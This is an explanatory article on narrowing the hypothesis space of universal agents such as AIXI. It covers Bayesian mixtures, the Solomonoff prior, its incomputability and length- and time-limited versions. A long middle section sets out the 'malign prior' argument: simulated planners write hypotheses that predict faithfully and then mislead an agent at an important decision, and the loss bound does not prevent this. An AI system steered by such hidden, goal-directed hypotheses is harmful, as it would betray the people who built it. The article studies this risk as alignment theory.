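# Restricting the hypothesis space of a universal agent

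## Universal agents and the reasons to narrow what they consider

A universal agent is an idealised mathematical model of a learner that starts out knowing almost nothing. It treats every rule that a computer could carry out as a possible account of its surroundings, weighs those rules by what it observes, and acts on the weighted result. The standard example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction with the theory of rational choice under uncertainty. No computer can run AIXI, and the rules it considers include some that a designer would not want an agent to act on. For both reasons, researchers have proposed ways to exclude some rules or give some less weight.

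### Environments, mixtures and updating

The setting is reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. An environment is a rule, possibly random, that gives the agent's next percept from that history. Write $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ for the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1 \dots e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1 \dots a_t$. (The double bar is there because actions are inputs; $\nu$ assigns them no probabilities.)

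The agent does not know which environment it is in. It begins with a hypothesis class $\mathcal{M}$, a finite or countably infinite set of candidate environments, and gives each candidate a prior weight $w(\nu) > 0$, with the weights summing to at most 1. Its predictions come from the Bayesian mixture, the weighted average of all the candidates, which Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, writes as

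$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

After each percept the agent rescales the weights. The new, or posterior, weight of a hypothesis is its prior weight times the probability it gave to what happened, divided by the mixture's probability for the same thing:

$$w(\nu \mid \text{history}) = \frac{w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})}.$$

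Suppose a box prints a 0 or a 1 at each step, regardless of what the agent does, and there are three hypotheses about it. The box prints a 0.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability given to a 0 | Product | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: prints 1 nine times in ten | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| B: a fair coin | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| C: prints 0 nine times in ten | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.5625 |

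The products add up to 0.4, which is the probability the mixture gave to a 0 beforehand. Dividing each product by 0.4 gives the last column. A has gone from most probable to least probable after a single observation, and the mixture now gives another 0 a probability of 0.675.

### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

Nothing so far settles which hypotheses belong in the class or what weights they should get. Solomonoff's answer was to admit everything a computer can generate and to weigh it by length of program. Feed a universal computer $U$ (one that can imitate any other) with random bits. The Solomonoff prior $M(x)$ is the probability that its output begins with the string $x$. As Leike and Hutter (2015) give it in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, the formula is

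$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. The weights are just coin-flipping odds: $L$ fair flips spell out a given $L$-bit program with probability $2^{-L}$. In the version for agents, an environment gets the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for it. Running time does not enter. A program that grinds for a million years over each percept weighs exactly as much as an equally long program that answers at once.

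The weights depend on which universal computer one picks. Switching computers changes program lengths by at most a constant, but the constant can be large, and Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that for any particular string the choice of computer can shift the answer by any amount. The class also has to include faulty programs, which stop producing output partway through, because no algorithm can list all the well-behaved computable environments and only those. Listing every program, faulty ones included, is easy. The mixture assigns some probability to programs that stop, so its probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than 1.

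AIXI adds action. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, builds it in two moves. Suppose first that the agent knows the true environment $\mu$. Then the best policy (a rule for choosing actions from histories) is simply the one with the highest expected total reward, and there is little left to discuss beyond the cost of finding it. Hutter then replaces the unknown $\mu$ with the mixture $\xi$ over all computable environments. For an agent that lives $m$ steps, the action at step $t$ is

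$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_t + \dots + r_m)\; \xi(e_{t:m} \mid e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{1:m}),$$

where $r_k$ is the reward in percept $e_k$. The alternation of sums and maxima is a search through a tree of possible futures. The agent averages over each percept that might come, assumes it will choose its best action in reply, and works back to the present. With an endless future, later rewards count for progressively less, so that the total stays finite.

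### What the mixture guarantees

The case for all this rests on a very short proof. Measure the quality of a prediction by its log loss, minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A prediction of one half costs one bit; a confident prediction that comes true costs almost nothing. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, and the true environment $\mu$ supplies one of them, so for any percepts $x$ (leaving the actions out of the notation)

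$$\xi(x) \ge w(\mu)\,\mu(x),$$

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) - \bigl(-\log_2 \mu(x)\bigr) \le -\log_2 w(\mu).$$

The left side of the second line is the mixture's total extra loss compared with a predictor that knew the true environment from the start. The right side does not grow with time. Under the Solomonoff prior, it is about the length in bits of the shortest program for the true environment, so in a world with a 1,000-bit program, the agent's extra loss over its whole existence is at most about 1,000 bits. In the toy example, the mixture lost 1.32 bits on the first 0 while C lost 0.15, and the difference of 1.17 bits is within the 2-bit bound for C.

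If the true environment is deterministic, the bound also limits the number of mistakes. Whenever the symbol that the mixture favours is wrong, the right one had a probability of at most one half, so the mistake uses up at least one bit of the bound. A bound of a thousand bits therefore allows at most a thousand mistakes. These can come late, though, because the probability that the Solomonoff prior gives to the right next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function would, as Leike notes.

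The proof does not require the class to be universal. It works for any class that contains the true hypothesis, a condition learning theorists call realizability, and a smaller class can make the bound better. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the extra loss is at most 10 bits.

The guarantee covers predictions of the percepts the agent actually receives, not those that would have followed other actions. According to Leike, the agent learns the value (expected future reward) of its own actions but need not learn the value of actions it never takes. This is because the update rule changes the relative weight of two hypotheses only when they assign different probabilities to something that happened. If they agree on everything the agent has seen, the ratio of their weights remains the same as in the prior.

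Because of this gap, the choice of prior can entirely determine the agent's behaviour. Leike shows this with a "dogmatic prior", which can be built around any computable policy, however poor. Each environment is given a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The prior moves nearly all of each environment's weight to its twin, leaving the original a small fraction $\varepsilon$. While the agent follows the policy, no observation can distinguish an environment from its twin. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent will keep to the policy for as long as the expected reward from following it is more than one hundredth of the maximum. Yet every environment keeps at least a hundredth of its old weight, so the log-loss guarantee worsens by less than seven bits.

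Leike's construction shows that universality alone does not make the choice of prior harmless. It does depend on a universal computer picked for the purpose, and one could object that nobody would choose such a prior. Hutter had given strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, based in part on a proof that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike shows that every policy meets this criterion in the class of all computable environments.

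### How far AIXI is from computable

No program can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly. If one could, we could use it to generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the prior gives a probability of at most one half. That procedure is itself a program, so the prior gives the sequence a fixed positive weight, and its total loss on the sequence must be finite. But the prior loses at least one bit at every step, which is a contradiction. Sterkenburg traces this style of argument to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. It shows that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that the predictor never learns.

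Although $M(x)$ is incomputable, one can approximate it from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ each time another program $p$ finishes printing $x$. The running total never falls, but one cannot tell how far it is from $M(x)$. A prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, so its estimates can rise or fall before they converge. Quantities of this kind are limit computable, meaning that some procedure produces a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer, without indicating when a guess is good enough. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable, since otherwise it is useless as a guide to practical research.

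AIXI in its original form, with an endless future, fails that standard for two reasons. First, when two actions have exactly the same expected reward, a procedure that only ever has estimates may keep swapping their order forever, and it can never confirm that they are equal. Second, Hutter's original formula for value in effect assumes that the stream of percepts never ends, and no procedure that keeps revising its guesses can always settle which programs produce percepts forever. Leike and Hutter fix the formula by defining value step by step, and they handle ties by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. The result is limit computable, but for at least some choices of universal computer, no program that stops with an answer can find even these nearly best actions.

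The same analysis shows that the agent's universal mixture over environments is what makes planning impossible to compute. If the environment is computable and the agent knows it, an ordinary program can find nearly optimal actions, though it may still be extremely slow.

### Two motives and two kinds of restriction

Computation is therefore one motive for narrowing the class, and the older one. Hutter calls incomputability the major drawback of his model, and in the same work proposes AIXItl, a version with limits on program length and running time, which still needs computation of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ for time limit $t$ and length limit $l$. Sterkenburg objects that describing such a limited version as an approximation that improves as the limits rise is not very informative, because any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's under some choice of universal computer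 and limits. And every method with finite limits has already lost the property that made the ideal attractive, its success on all computable sequences. He advises thinking hard about the assumptions that a given learner makes, because it is bound to make some. His advice is supported by the diagonal argument, which shows that an agent that can run has a restricted class whether or not its designer chose one.

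A newer reason to restrict the class is safety. A class that contains every program includes manipulative hypotheses, which predict well until a false prediction would steer the agent toward some end. Until then, they lose no weight relative to the true hypothesis, for the same reason that the twins in the dogmatic prior lose none. Leike's theorem proves that hypotheses the agent never tests can determine what it does. However, the theorem concerns a deliberately rigged prior, so it does not show that manipulative hypotheses carry much weight under an ordinary one.

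A designer can act on either motive by excluding a hypothesis, which means giving it a weight of zero, or by penalising it with a lower weight. Updating multiplies weights, so no amount of evidence can bring back an excluded hypothesis. In the example of the box that prints digits, if C is true but the designer has excluded it, the mixture drifts toward the fair coin and stays there, losing on average about 0.53 bits more per step than C would, forever. If the designer has instead cut C's weight from 1/4 to 1/1,024 and left the others alone, ten 0s in a row are enough for C to overtake the fair coin, and the total extra loss relative to C never exceeds 10 bits. In general, a penalty of $k$ bits, which multiplies a weight by $2^{-k}$, adds at most $k$ bits to the guaranteed limit on extra loss in that environment, while exclusion removes the guarantee.

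A predictor can still do well when its hypothesis class excludes the truth. A coin whose bias is an incomputable number lies outside Solomonoff's class, but Leike notes that the Solomonoff prior still predicts it well because the class contains coins with biases arbitrarily close to the true one. If the class contains no such close approximations, it is misspecified, and the loss can keep growing.

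For safety, though, exclusion has the advantage over a penalty. A penalised hypothesis regains weight by predicting better than its rivals, and a manipulative hypothesis is by definition one that predicts well for as long as this serves the manipulation. A penalty keeps its weight low only if the truth, or something close enough to it, has more weight and predicts about as well. Exclusion removes it permanently, provided the designer can find a rule that rejects it and keeps the true environment.

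## How a hypothesis could manipulate the agent

The dogmatic prior that Leike describes misleads an agent because someone designed it to. In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, argued that the ordinary Solomonoff prior might also mislead an agent, though nobody designed it to. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings in one of those universes could have reasons to tamper with the predictions of an agent in another. Most of the debate since has taken place on the forum LessWrong. The argument is an informal chain of more or less plausible steps, and people who have thought about it for years still disagree over whether it works.

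### From short programs to planners

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives a fuller version of the argument, starting with the task of predicting what a particular person will type next. Many programs could do this. One simulates the person and the room, another simulates the Earth, and another simulates the entire universe from its beginning and then locates the keyboard. This last program would take extremely long to run, but the Solomonoff prior does not penalize running time, and the initial state of a universe may take fewer bits to describe than the present state of the Earth. Most of the program's bits would go to the instructions for finding that one keyboard in the universe.

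Another program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and reports what the person types in their simulation. An indirect program can be shorter than a direct one, as an example from Xu shows. In a hypothetical version of the programming language Python, every character has to be typed ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and call the command that runs text as code, so that only the command has to be typed with repeated characters. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, they would not help, because nearly all the short programs would bypass them.

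A hypothesis that simulates another universe could be short, partly because lawful physics needs very little code. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on how many of their neighbours are on, fits into a few dozen bytes and produces very intricate patterns. Suppose that beings who can plan evolve in such a universe and gradually gain control of more of it. They study their physics, find it simple, and infer that short programs generate their universe. They can also infer that those programs have weight in the Solomonoff prior of anyone, anywhere, who uses one.

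A program in the prior also has to print something, so it needs a rule for reading a string out of the simulation, such as the state of one particular cell at regular intervals. Whoever controls that cell controls what the program predicts. Xu gives an example in which we have this control. A program simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. By moving iron, people could make the program print any message they liked, but its rule is too elaborate for it to have much weight in the prior. The planners would look for the simplest rules and take control of as many of the corresponding places as they could.

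To decide what to write there, they look for universes in which somebody uses the Solomonoff prior to make an important decision. They simulate the observations that this decision-maker receives and write them out faithfully, so that the program predicts well and keeps its weight. When the decision comes, they write something else. Xu suggests that a tempting target would be the choice of which program to run next, since a well-chosen false prediction could get the planners themselves written into the other universe. A simulated world whose inhabitants shape a program's output in this way is called a host universe, and the program that runs it is called a manipulative hypothesis.

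One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then stops doing so must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly, because it needs an extra instruction for when to stop. Xu answers that the program contains no such instruction. It contains some physics, a starting state and a reading rule, and the inhabitants of the host universe come up with the rest. This answers the objection, but the argument then depends on whether a description of the host universe and the route from it to the agent's observations can be as short as a direct description of the agent's own world.

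### Counting the bits

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, calls the agent's world Predictoria and the host universe Adversaria, and quotes an accounting by Wei Dai that covers the simplest case. Let both universes have the same laws of physics $P$ and differ only in their starting conditions, $I_{\text{true}}$ and $I_{\text{host}}$. Write $K(x \mid y)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when given $y$. The two hypotheses then have lengths of about

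$$L_{\text{true}} = K(P) + K(I_{\text{true}} \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to the agent} \mid \dots),$$

$$L_{\text{host}} = K(P) + K(I_{\text{host}} \mid P) + K(\text{pointer to the simulation} \mid \dots).$$

A pointer here is the information that specifies where in the universe to read the percepts. The laws contribute equally to both lines, so they cancel. The second line omits the host's technology, its inhabitants' motives and their plans for intervening, because these arise from running the physics forward. Some invented figures show how small a difference can change which hypothesis gets more weight.

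| Part of the program | True hypothesis (bits) | Host hypothesis (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 150 | 150 |
| Starting conditions | 50 | 50 |
| Pointer | 100 | 90 |
| Total | 300 | 290 |

The host hypothesis is 10 bits shorter, so it starts out with $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times the weight of the truth.

Dai argues that the pointer to a simulation would be the shorter one because there could be so many simulations. An advanced civilisation could run a trillion simulations of the agent's planet, each about as easy to specify as the original, and their combined weight would then far exceed the original's. A commenter under Wyeth's post denies that a trillion simulations get a trillion times the weight of one, and this is right if the pointer has to pick one simulation from the whole batch. That choice takes about 40 bits, so each simulation gets $2^{-40}$ of the batch's weight, and the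 trillion simulations together get roughly the weight of the batch. The comparison therefore depends on the share of places where a reading rule would find the agent or a simulation of it. The host hypothesis gets more weight if a short reading rule applied to the host universe is more likely to land on a simulation of the agent than a short reading rule applied to the agent's world is to land on the agent. Dai also has to assume that civilisations fairly often run simulations of this sort.

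When the host has its own physics, its program must specify both the host's laws and which universe the inhabitants are simulating. Specifying the simulated universe takes about as many bits as the agent's laws, which are all the true hypothesis has to specify besides the pointer. However, the host's program needs fewer bits for its pointer. A reading rule applied directly to the agent's universe could select any location, such as the inside of a star, so it needs bits to pick out a sensor attached to something that makes decisions. The host's inhabitants simulate decision makers, so its program can leave out much of that specification. Wyeth therefore reduces the problem to comparing the bits needed to specify the host's physics with the bits needed to point to the agent directly.

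Programmers competing to write the shortest code have written the Game of Life in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern from which intelligent life could develop and 2 for the reading rule, and estimates a total of about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The figure for the starting pattern is the least certain. Small patterns that grow forever or copy themselves are known, but Xu acknowledges that he is only guessing that intelligence could develop from a pattern in an eight-by-eight square.

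What LessWrong writers call the anthropic update offsets at least some of the 128 bits for the host. The length of a program depends on the universal computer that defines the prior, so planners can ignore every universe whose inhabitants use a computer on which the host looks complicated. Xu guesses that this leaves them between one universe in a million and one in a billion to consider, which lets them concentrate their predictions by the same factor and gain 20 to 30 bits. If only one decision in a thousand is worth influencing, they gain another 10. The remaining 90 or so bits would have to come from not having to specify what a decision maker is and where to find one. A gain that large isn't absurd, since singling out one planet among $10^{24}$ takes 80 bits by itself, but it is far from established.

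Xu instead estimates that by the time anyone uses the Solomonoff prior for an important decision, the agent's observations will contain at least a megabyte of information about its situation, so only programs of about a million bytes or more will survive. A host universe takes up perhaps a thousand of those bytes, which leaves plenty of room for details that would make its inhabitants care about this decision in particular. But the true hypothesis can use the same million bytes, so Xu's estimate shows that a host universe would fit inside the surviving programs and is little evidence of whether it makes them shorter.

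There is also reason to think that the host's lead cannot be very large. Wyeth observes that intelligent life pervades the host universe, so specifying what intelligence is takes few extra bits once the host's physics is given. A program for the agent's real world could therefore run the host universe to find out what intelligence looks like, then search for it in the real universe. Such a program would be about as long as the host hypothesis, apart from the search instructions, and it would make no false predictions.

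### Why the loss bound does not exclude it

A hypothesis could manipulate the agent even though the Solomonoff prior guarantees that the agent's total extra loss never exceeds the length of the true hypothesis. Suppose a manipulative hypothesis $h$ gives every percept the same probability as the true hypothesis until a decision at step $T$. Updating doesn't change the odds between the two while they agree. If $h$ is 10 bits longer than the true hypothesis, its odds are 1 to 1,024 at the start and still 1 to 1,024 after a billion correct predictions.

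At those odds, $h$ can do little damage. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and these two hypotheses are the only serious ones left, $h$ can shift the expected reward of an action by at most about a thousandth, so it can change the agent's choice only when actions are nearly tied. If $h$ is instead 10 bits shorter than the other hypothesis, as in the table, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in its favour, and at step $T$ the agent assigns a probability of only about 0.001 to what will actually happen. The next percept gives the agent a log loss of about 10 bits and removes almost all of $h$'s weight. The agent then believes the truth, but it has already acted.

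The guarantee on the agent's loss permits this kind of manipulation. If the true hypothesis is 300 bits long, the guarantee allows the agent up to 300 bits of loss. Each time the agent gives the truth a probability of only 0.001, it loses $\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$ bits, so the guarantee allows about 30 such errors. It doesn't restrict when they occur, so they could fall on the 30 most important decisions the agent ever makes.

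Using up the whole budget this way would require an odd arrangement in which 30 manipulative hypotheses deviate one after another, each with about a thousand times the combined weight of the truth and all the deviators still to come. The first would need nearly half of the agent's prior weight. If manipulative hypotheses together outweigh the truth by only 10 bits, they can cause one such error, or ten in which the agent gives the truth an even chance. An agent that can recover from its mistakes could tolerate that, but a single error may be all the planners want. Spread over a million steps, that error adds only 0.00001 bits to the average loss.

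Two commenters under Wyeth's post, Lucius Bushnaq and Jeremy Gillen, disagreed about this point (the exchange is also in *All of Lucius Bushnaq's Comments + Replies*). Bushnaq defended a version of Solomonoff induction that limits program length and running time. He explains in *From SLT to AIT NN generalisation out of distribution* that the conventional error bound still holds for this version, provided that a program within the limits generates the data. Gillen asked how anyone could know that the programs such a predictor finds will generalise well and have no goals of their own. Bushnaq answered that the error bounds ensure this. Gillen thought the bounds were asymptotic or average-case and useless for this purpose, and said he might pay $400 for a post that showed otherwise. Bushnaq replied that the bound limits the total expected error over all the data. Gillen said he knew the bound,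 but that a program with its own goals would stay well below it and could choose when to make its errors.

Bushnaq is right that the bound is on total loss, so the number of bad errors is finite. But the calculation supports Gillen's view that the bound does not rule out manipulation. Gillen also mentions a method that uses less of the loss budget: a hypothesis can make false predictions about actions, which then make the agent unlikely to take them. As with the twins in Leike's dogmatic prior, no percept ever tests such predictions, so the loss budget does not limit them.

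### A predictor that is not part of its world

Wyeth had previously argued against Christiano. He thought the Solomonoff prior weighs evidence properly, so its probabilities should track reality and not be especially vulnerable to attack. He changed his mind, in part, after talking with other researchers at a conference, especially Sam Eisenstat.

Wyeth was persuaded by an argument about the pointer. A hypothesis in the Solomonoff prior is a program that prints percepts, and the prior gives no extra weight to programs in which those percepts reach something that makes predictions. The data might as well be temperature readings from inside a star. But we know that anything doing inference about our universe is part of our universe. Because the prior leaves this out, the true hypothesis needs extra bits in its pointer to encode it. A host hypothesis needs fewer, because its inhabitants only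 bother to simulate decision makers. Wyeth regards this as an apparent mistake in the prior, and we should expect that somebody could exploit such a mistake.

Wyeth compares the result to an argument for the existence of God, addressed to someone who believes that the mind stands outside the physical world. Such a person would find it surprising to be a thinking being and not a rock. Perhaps another thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in them, in which case they should find out what He wants. Wyeth first thought this was a bad argument that Solomonoff induction would reject. He now thinks that an agent using the Solomonoff prior would take it more seriously than we might, because its own existence inside a robot would surprise it.

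A long review published under Xu's essay takes this diagnosis further. It calls an agent "cartesian" if its hypotheses refer directly to its own actions and observations, as if from outside the world. Each hypothesis then needs bridge rules that connect the state of the world to what the agent sees, and manipulative hypotheses win because their bridge rules are simpler. The reviewer argues that the problem isn't specific to the Solomonoff prior. Any cartesian agent is exposed if it favours simple explanations and can reason well enough to work out which universes would simulate it. The reviewer expects every powerful agent to favour simplicity, and considers it very dangerous to rely on an agent being unable to do the reasoning. If correct, this argument counts against restrictions that only make the hypothesis class smaller or faster, but it is informal, and the reviewer leaves the analysis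 for later.

### What the host universe would need

Even after his change of mind, Wyeth guesses that the Solomonoff prior is probably not malign "in practice". For the argument to work, the host must meet many conditions. It must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve in it, because a program with intelligence written into it could point to the agent directly and skip the host. Evolution must not take too long, because a very late date may take many bits to specify (a difficulty Wyeth credits to Abram Demski). The inhabitants need enough computing power for all the simulations. They must also care a great deal about universes they can affect only by being simulated there, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with the inhabitants of other hosts, who are hard to study because no computable universe contains a machine that calculates the Solomonoff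 prior.

Manipulation also depends on the agent's world, which should be computable and preferably simple, or the host will need far more simulations to include it. The agent must be able to reason about the host, at least roughly, before it can respond to what the host's inhabitants want.

Xu points out that the argument needs only one universe that meets these demands. If one simple universe in a million met them all, selecting it would add about 20 bits to the program, which matters but is not prohibitive. Doubts that apply to every universe are more serious. If no sensible civilisation would care about this kind of influence, searching more universes would not help the argument much.

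Two narrower objections are weaker than they look. The first is that intelligent life appears late in a universe, whereas the simplest reading rules begin at the first moment, so the planners never control the places those rules read. Christiano replies that the true hypothesis has the same handicap, because it must also begin reading at a late and particular time. The second is that planners with opposing aims will cancel each other out. Xu suggests that a hundred equally influential civilisations could each attempt the manipulation with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise stay out. Each then gets a hundredth of the gains on average, for a penalty of $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. The computing power needed for the simulations is a harder objection to dismiss. Planners have other uses for their computers, and a rough simulation won't be enough if the agent's decision depends on fine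 historical detail. Xu calls this an empirical question.

Manipulation also becomes harder for the host over time, because its hypothesis has to specify when the intervention comes. Only 1,023 binary strings are shorter than 10 bits, so at most 1,023 moments have descriptions that short, and the same counting applies at any length. Moments with short descriptions must therefore become rare. Dai's partial answer is that the inhabitants can stop a simulation once they have intervened in it and use the computer for a new one that starts from an untouched copy of the present. The weight of simulations that haven't deviated yet would then persist as the agent's observations accumulate. Wyeth thinks that the agent eventually learns it is not in a simulation of this type, but he agrees that this is slow and that fear of intervention could influence the agent for many years, especially around important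 decisions.

Bushnaq is more sceptical than Wyeth. He expects any attempt to formalise the argument to fail, on either one of these obstacles or one not yet listed, because he finds the Solomonoff prior very natural and robust.

### Manipulated, or merely correct?

Wyeth's earlier view was that there is no attack to defend against. On this view, if the best available weighing of evidence implies that the agent is probably in a simulation whose owners are about to intervene, the agent should believe it, and so should we. This is right only if the Solomonoff weights correctly measure, to within a few bits, where an agent is likely to find itself. That is a demanding requirement because the weights depend on the choice of universal computer, and Wyeth's point about the missing knowledge gives a specific reason to think they are biased towards the host. The people who build an agent also care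 what happens in the world where they built it. If the agent gives up something valuable there because it thinks it is probably elsewhere, it doesn't help them that its beliefs were in some sense well calibrated.

Garrett Baker, another commenter under Wyeth's post, suspects that the problem belongs more to decision theory than to the theory of belief. Planners will only simulate an agent if they expect it to do what they want, so they have no reason to simulate one that reliably refuses. Xu considers a similar idea on a larger scale, in which nobody gains by corrupting the Solomonoff prior because every civilisation distrusts it and declines to use it. Someone in the thread objected to Baker's idea that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can refuse anything, and that this model comes from the prior. A manipulative hypothesis is not labelled as such, and the agent simply predicts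 that most of its options will end terribly. Baker's proposal therefore requires the agent to recognise which of its predictions come from planners with an interest in its response, but a mixture over programs gives it only probabilities.

Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the manipulation problem depends little on Solomonoff induction. He considers an oracle, a system that humanity builds to answer questions, and asks how someone could manipulate it. His argument uses the number of simulated oracles relative to real ones in place of program length. If an oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation, and that the simulators will make a certain answer come true, it can honestly predict that answer whatever prior it began with. Adjusting program lengths therefore wouldn't fix the problem. However, the argument requires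 the oracle to reach fairly definite conclusions about who would simulate it and what they want. One commenter under Wyeth's post thinks Christiano's argument fails at this step, because the hypothesis that one is in some simulation fits every possible observation and so gives no information about the simulators' values. Wyeth answers that a single dominant host would have predictable values, at least in principle, and that even several hosts might happen to push in the same direction.

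One can also accept the argument but deny that it matters much. Charlie Steiner does so in the title of a 2022 post, *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal* (listed in abramdemski's index of the debate, *Malign Prior Arguments*). The obvious reason to agree is that nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior. Xu concedes that the argument might therefore be irrelevant to the real world, and Wyeth notes that any robot we could build would use an approximation, to which the argument may or may not apply. An approximation would avoid the problem only if it excluded the programs that contain planners, or gave them too little weight to matter, while keeping the programs that predict well.

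## Cutting off long and slow programs

The bluntest way to make a universal mixture computable is to fix two limits, one on the length of programs and one on their running time, and to throw out every hypothesis that exceeds either. Let $L$ be the greatest length in bits. Let $T$ be the greatest number of computing steps that a program may take per cycle, a cycle being one action and the percept that follows it. The cut-off mixture is the weighted sum over the programs that remain, which Hutter writes, in slightly different notation, as

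$$\xi^{T,L}(e_{1:n} \,\|\, a_{1:n}) = \sum_{\nu\,:\,|\nu| \le L,\ \text{time}(\nu) \le T} 2^{-|\nu|}\, \nu(e_{1:n} \,\|\, a_{1:n}),$$

where $|\nu|$ is the length of the program for $\nu$. Only finitely many programs meet the limits, and each one either answers in time or drops out, so a computer can evaluate the sum by running them all. As both limits grow without end, the sum turns into the full universal mixture.

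Bushnaq builds the mixture slightly differently, giving equal weight to every string of exactly $L$ bits. His machine halts when a program reaches a fixed limit on steps or memory. Shorter programs still get more weight, because more strings run them. If $L$ is 40 and a program needs only 30 bits, the last ten can be anything, so 1,024 different strings run that program, and their total weight is $1{,}024 \times 2^{-40} = 2^{-30}$. His programs also output probabilities rather than definite symbols, which is necessary for a finite class. In a noisy world, every program that predicts a single next symbol with certainty will eventually be wrong, and a mixture of such programs would end up with no hypotheses.

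### The guarantee that remains

The full mixture's limit on extra log loss survives the cut-off in a weaker form. Bushnaq shows that for any program $p$ inside the limits, and any number of predictions $N$,

$$\text{expected loss of the mixture} \;\le\; \text{expected loss of } p \;+\; |p|.$$

The proof is the same as for the full mixture. It doesn't require $p$ to be the truth, so the bound holds for every program inside the limits at once, and different programs can give the tightest bound at different times. Suppose a crude 20-bit program loses 0.01 bits per prediction more than the truth, and a refined 38-bit program loses only 0.001 bits more. For the first 2,000 predictions, the crude program gives the tighter bound on the mixture's extra loss. After 10,000 predictions, the bound from the crude program is 120 bits, while the bound from the refined program is 48.

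The bound in this example keeps rising, by a thousandth of a bit per prediction, because neither program matches the true environment exactly. If the true environment fits inside the limits, the rising term vanishes and the bound is constant again. If nothing inside the limits predicts well, the inequality still holds, but the bound is too loose to be useful. Bushnaq observes that people predict much of the world fairly well with a feasible amount of computing, though he does not claim to know why efficient predictors should exist. He thinks that for some problems there probably isn't one. Hutter expects the true environment to fit within reasonable limits in many tasks of classification, sequence prediction and function minimisation. He is less hopeful about strategic games, where the environment includes an opponent who may be very hard to compute, and about the chemistry of biomolecules.

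The limits also make the agent depend more on the choice of universal computer. With the Solomonoff prior, changing computers adds a constant number of bits to program length. With the limits, the change in running time matters too. According to Bushnaq, a program that takes $t$ steps on one machine may take on the order of $t \log_2 t$ on another, while its memory use grows only by a constant factor. For a million steps the logarithm is about 20, so a designer who changes machines might have to raise $T$ by a factor of 20 times some constant to keep the same programs in the class.

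### The price of running everything

There are about $2^{L+1}$ binary strings of up to $L$ bits, so running each for $T$ steps takes about $2^{L+1} \times T$ steps. If $T$ is a million, a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second can run $10^{12}$ programs a second.

| Length limit $L$ | Programs to run | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ | 2 seconds |
| 60 bits | $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ | 27 days |
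| 80 bits | $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ | 77,000 years |
| 100 bits | $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ | 80 billion years |

Forty bits is five bytes, enough to store a five-letter word. Faster hardware barely helps, since a computer a thousand times as fast allows only ten more bits.

These figures are for prediction alone. Planning multiplies them, because the agent has to evaluate the mixture along every path in its tree of possible futures. With $|A|$ possible actions, $|E|$ possible percepts and a search $h$ steps deep, planning takes time of the order of $(|A|\,|E|)^h \cdot 2^L \cdot T$. Two actions, two percepts and ten steps give about a million paths, so the agent with $L = 40$ needs 27 days to choose each action.

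Hutter worked through this version and dropped it, mainly because he could only show that the agent does as well as agents that plan by brute force with a short, fast model of their environment. It also needs $2^L$ times as much computation as they do, but this was not his main complaint. In chess, the guarantee covers players who try all lines of play for as long as their time allows, and those players are very poor. Good chess programs skip hopeless lines and reuse earlier analysis. A limit on environment models doesn't account for this skill, because the skill is in the policy. His complaint is weaker for predicting a stream of bits, where running the model and making the decision take the same time to within a factor of two. Even there, the guarantee leaves out predictors that reuse work from earlier cycles. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*,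 a short account of the same theory, describes approximation by computable versions of the universal prior as crude.

### AIXItl searches over policies

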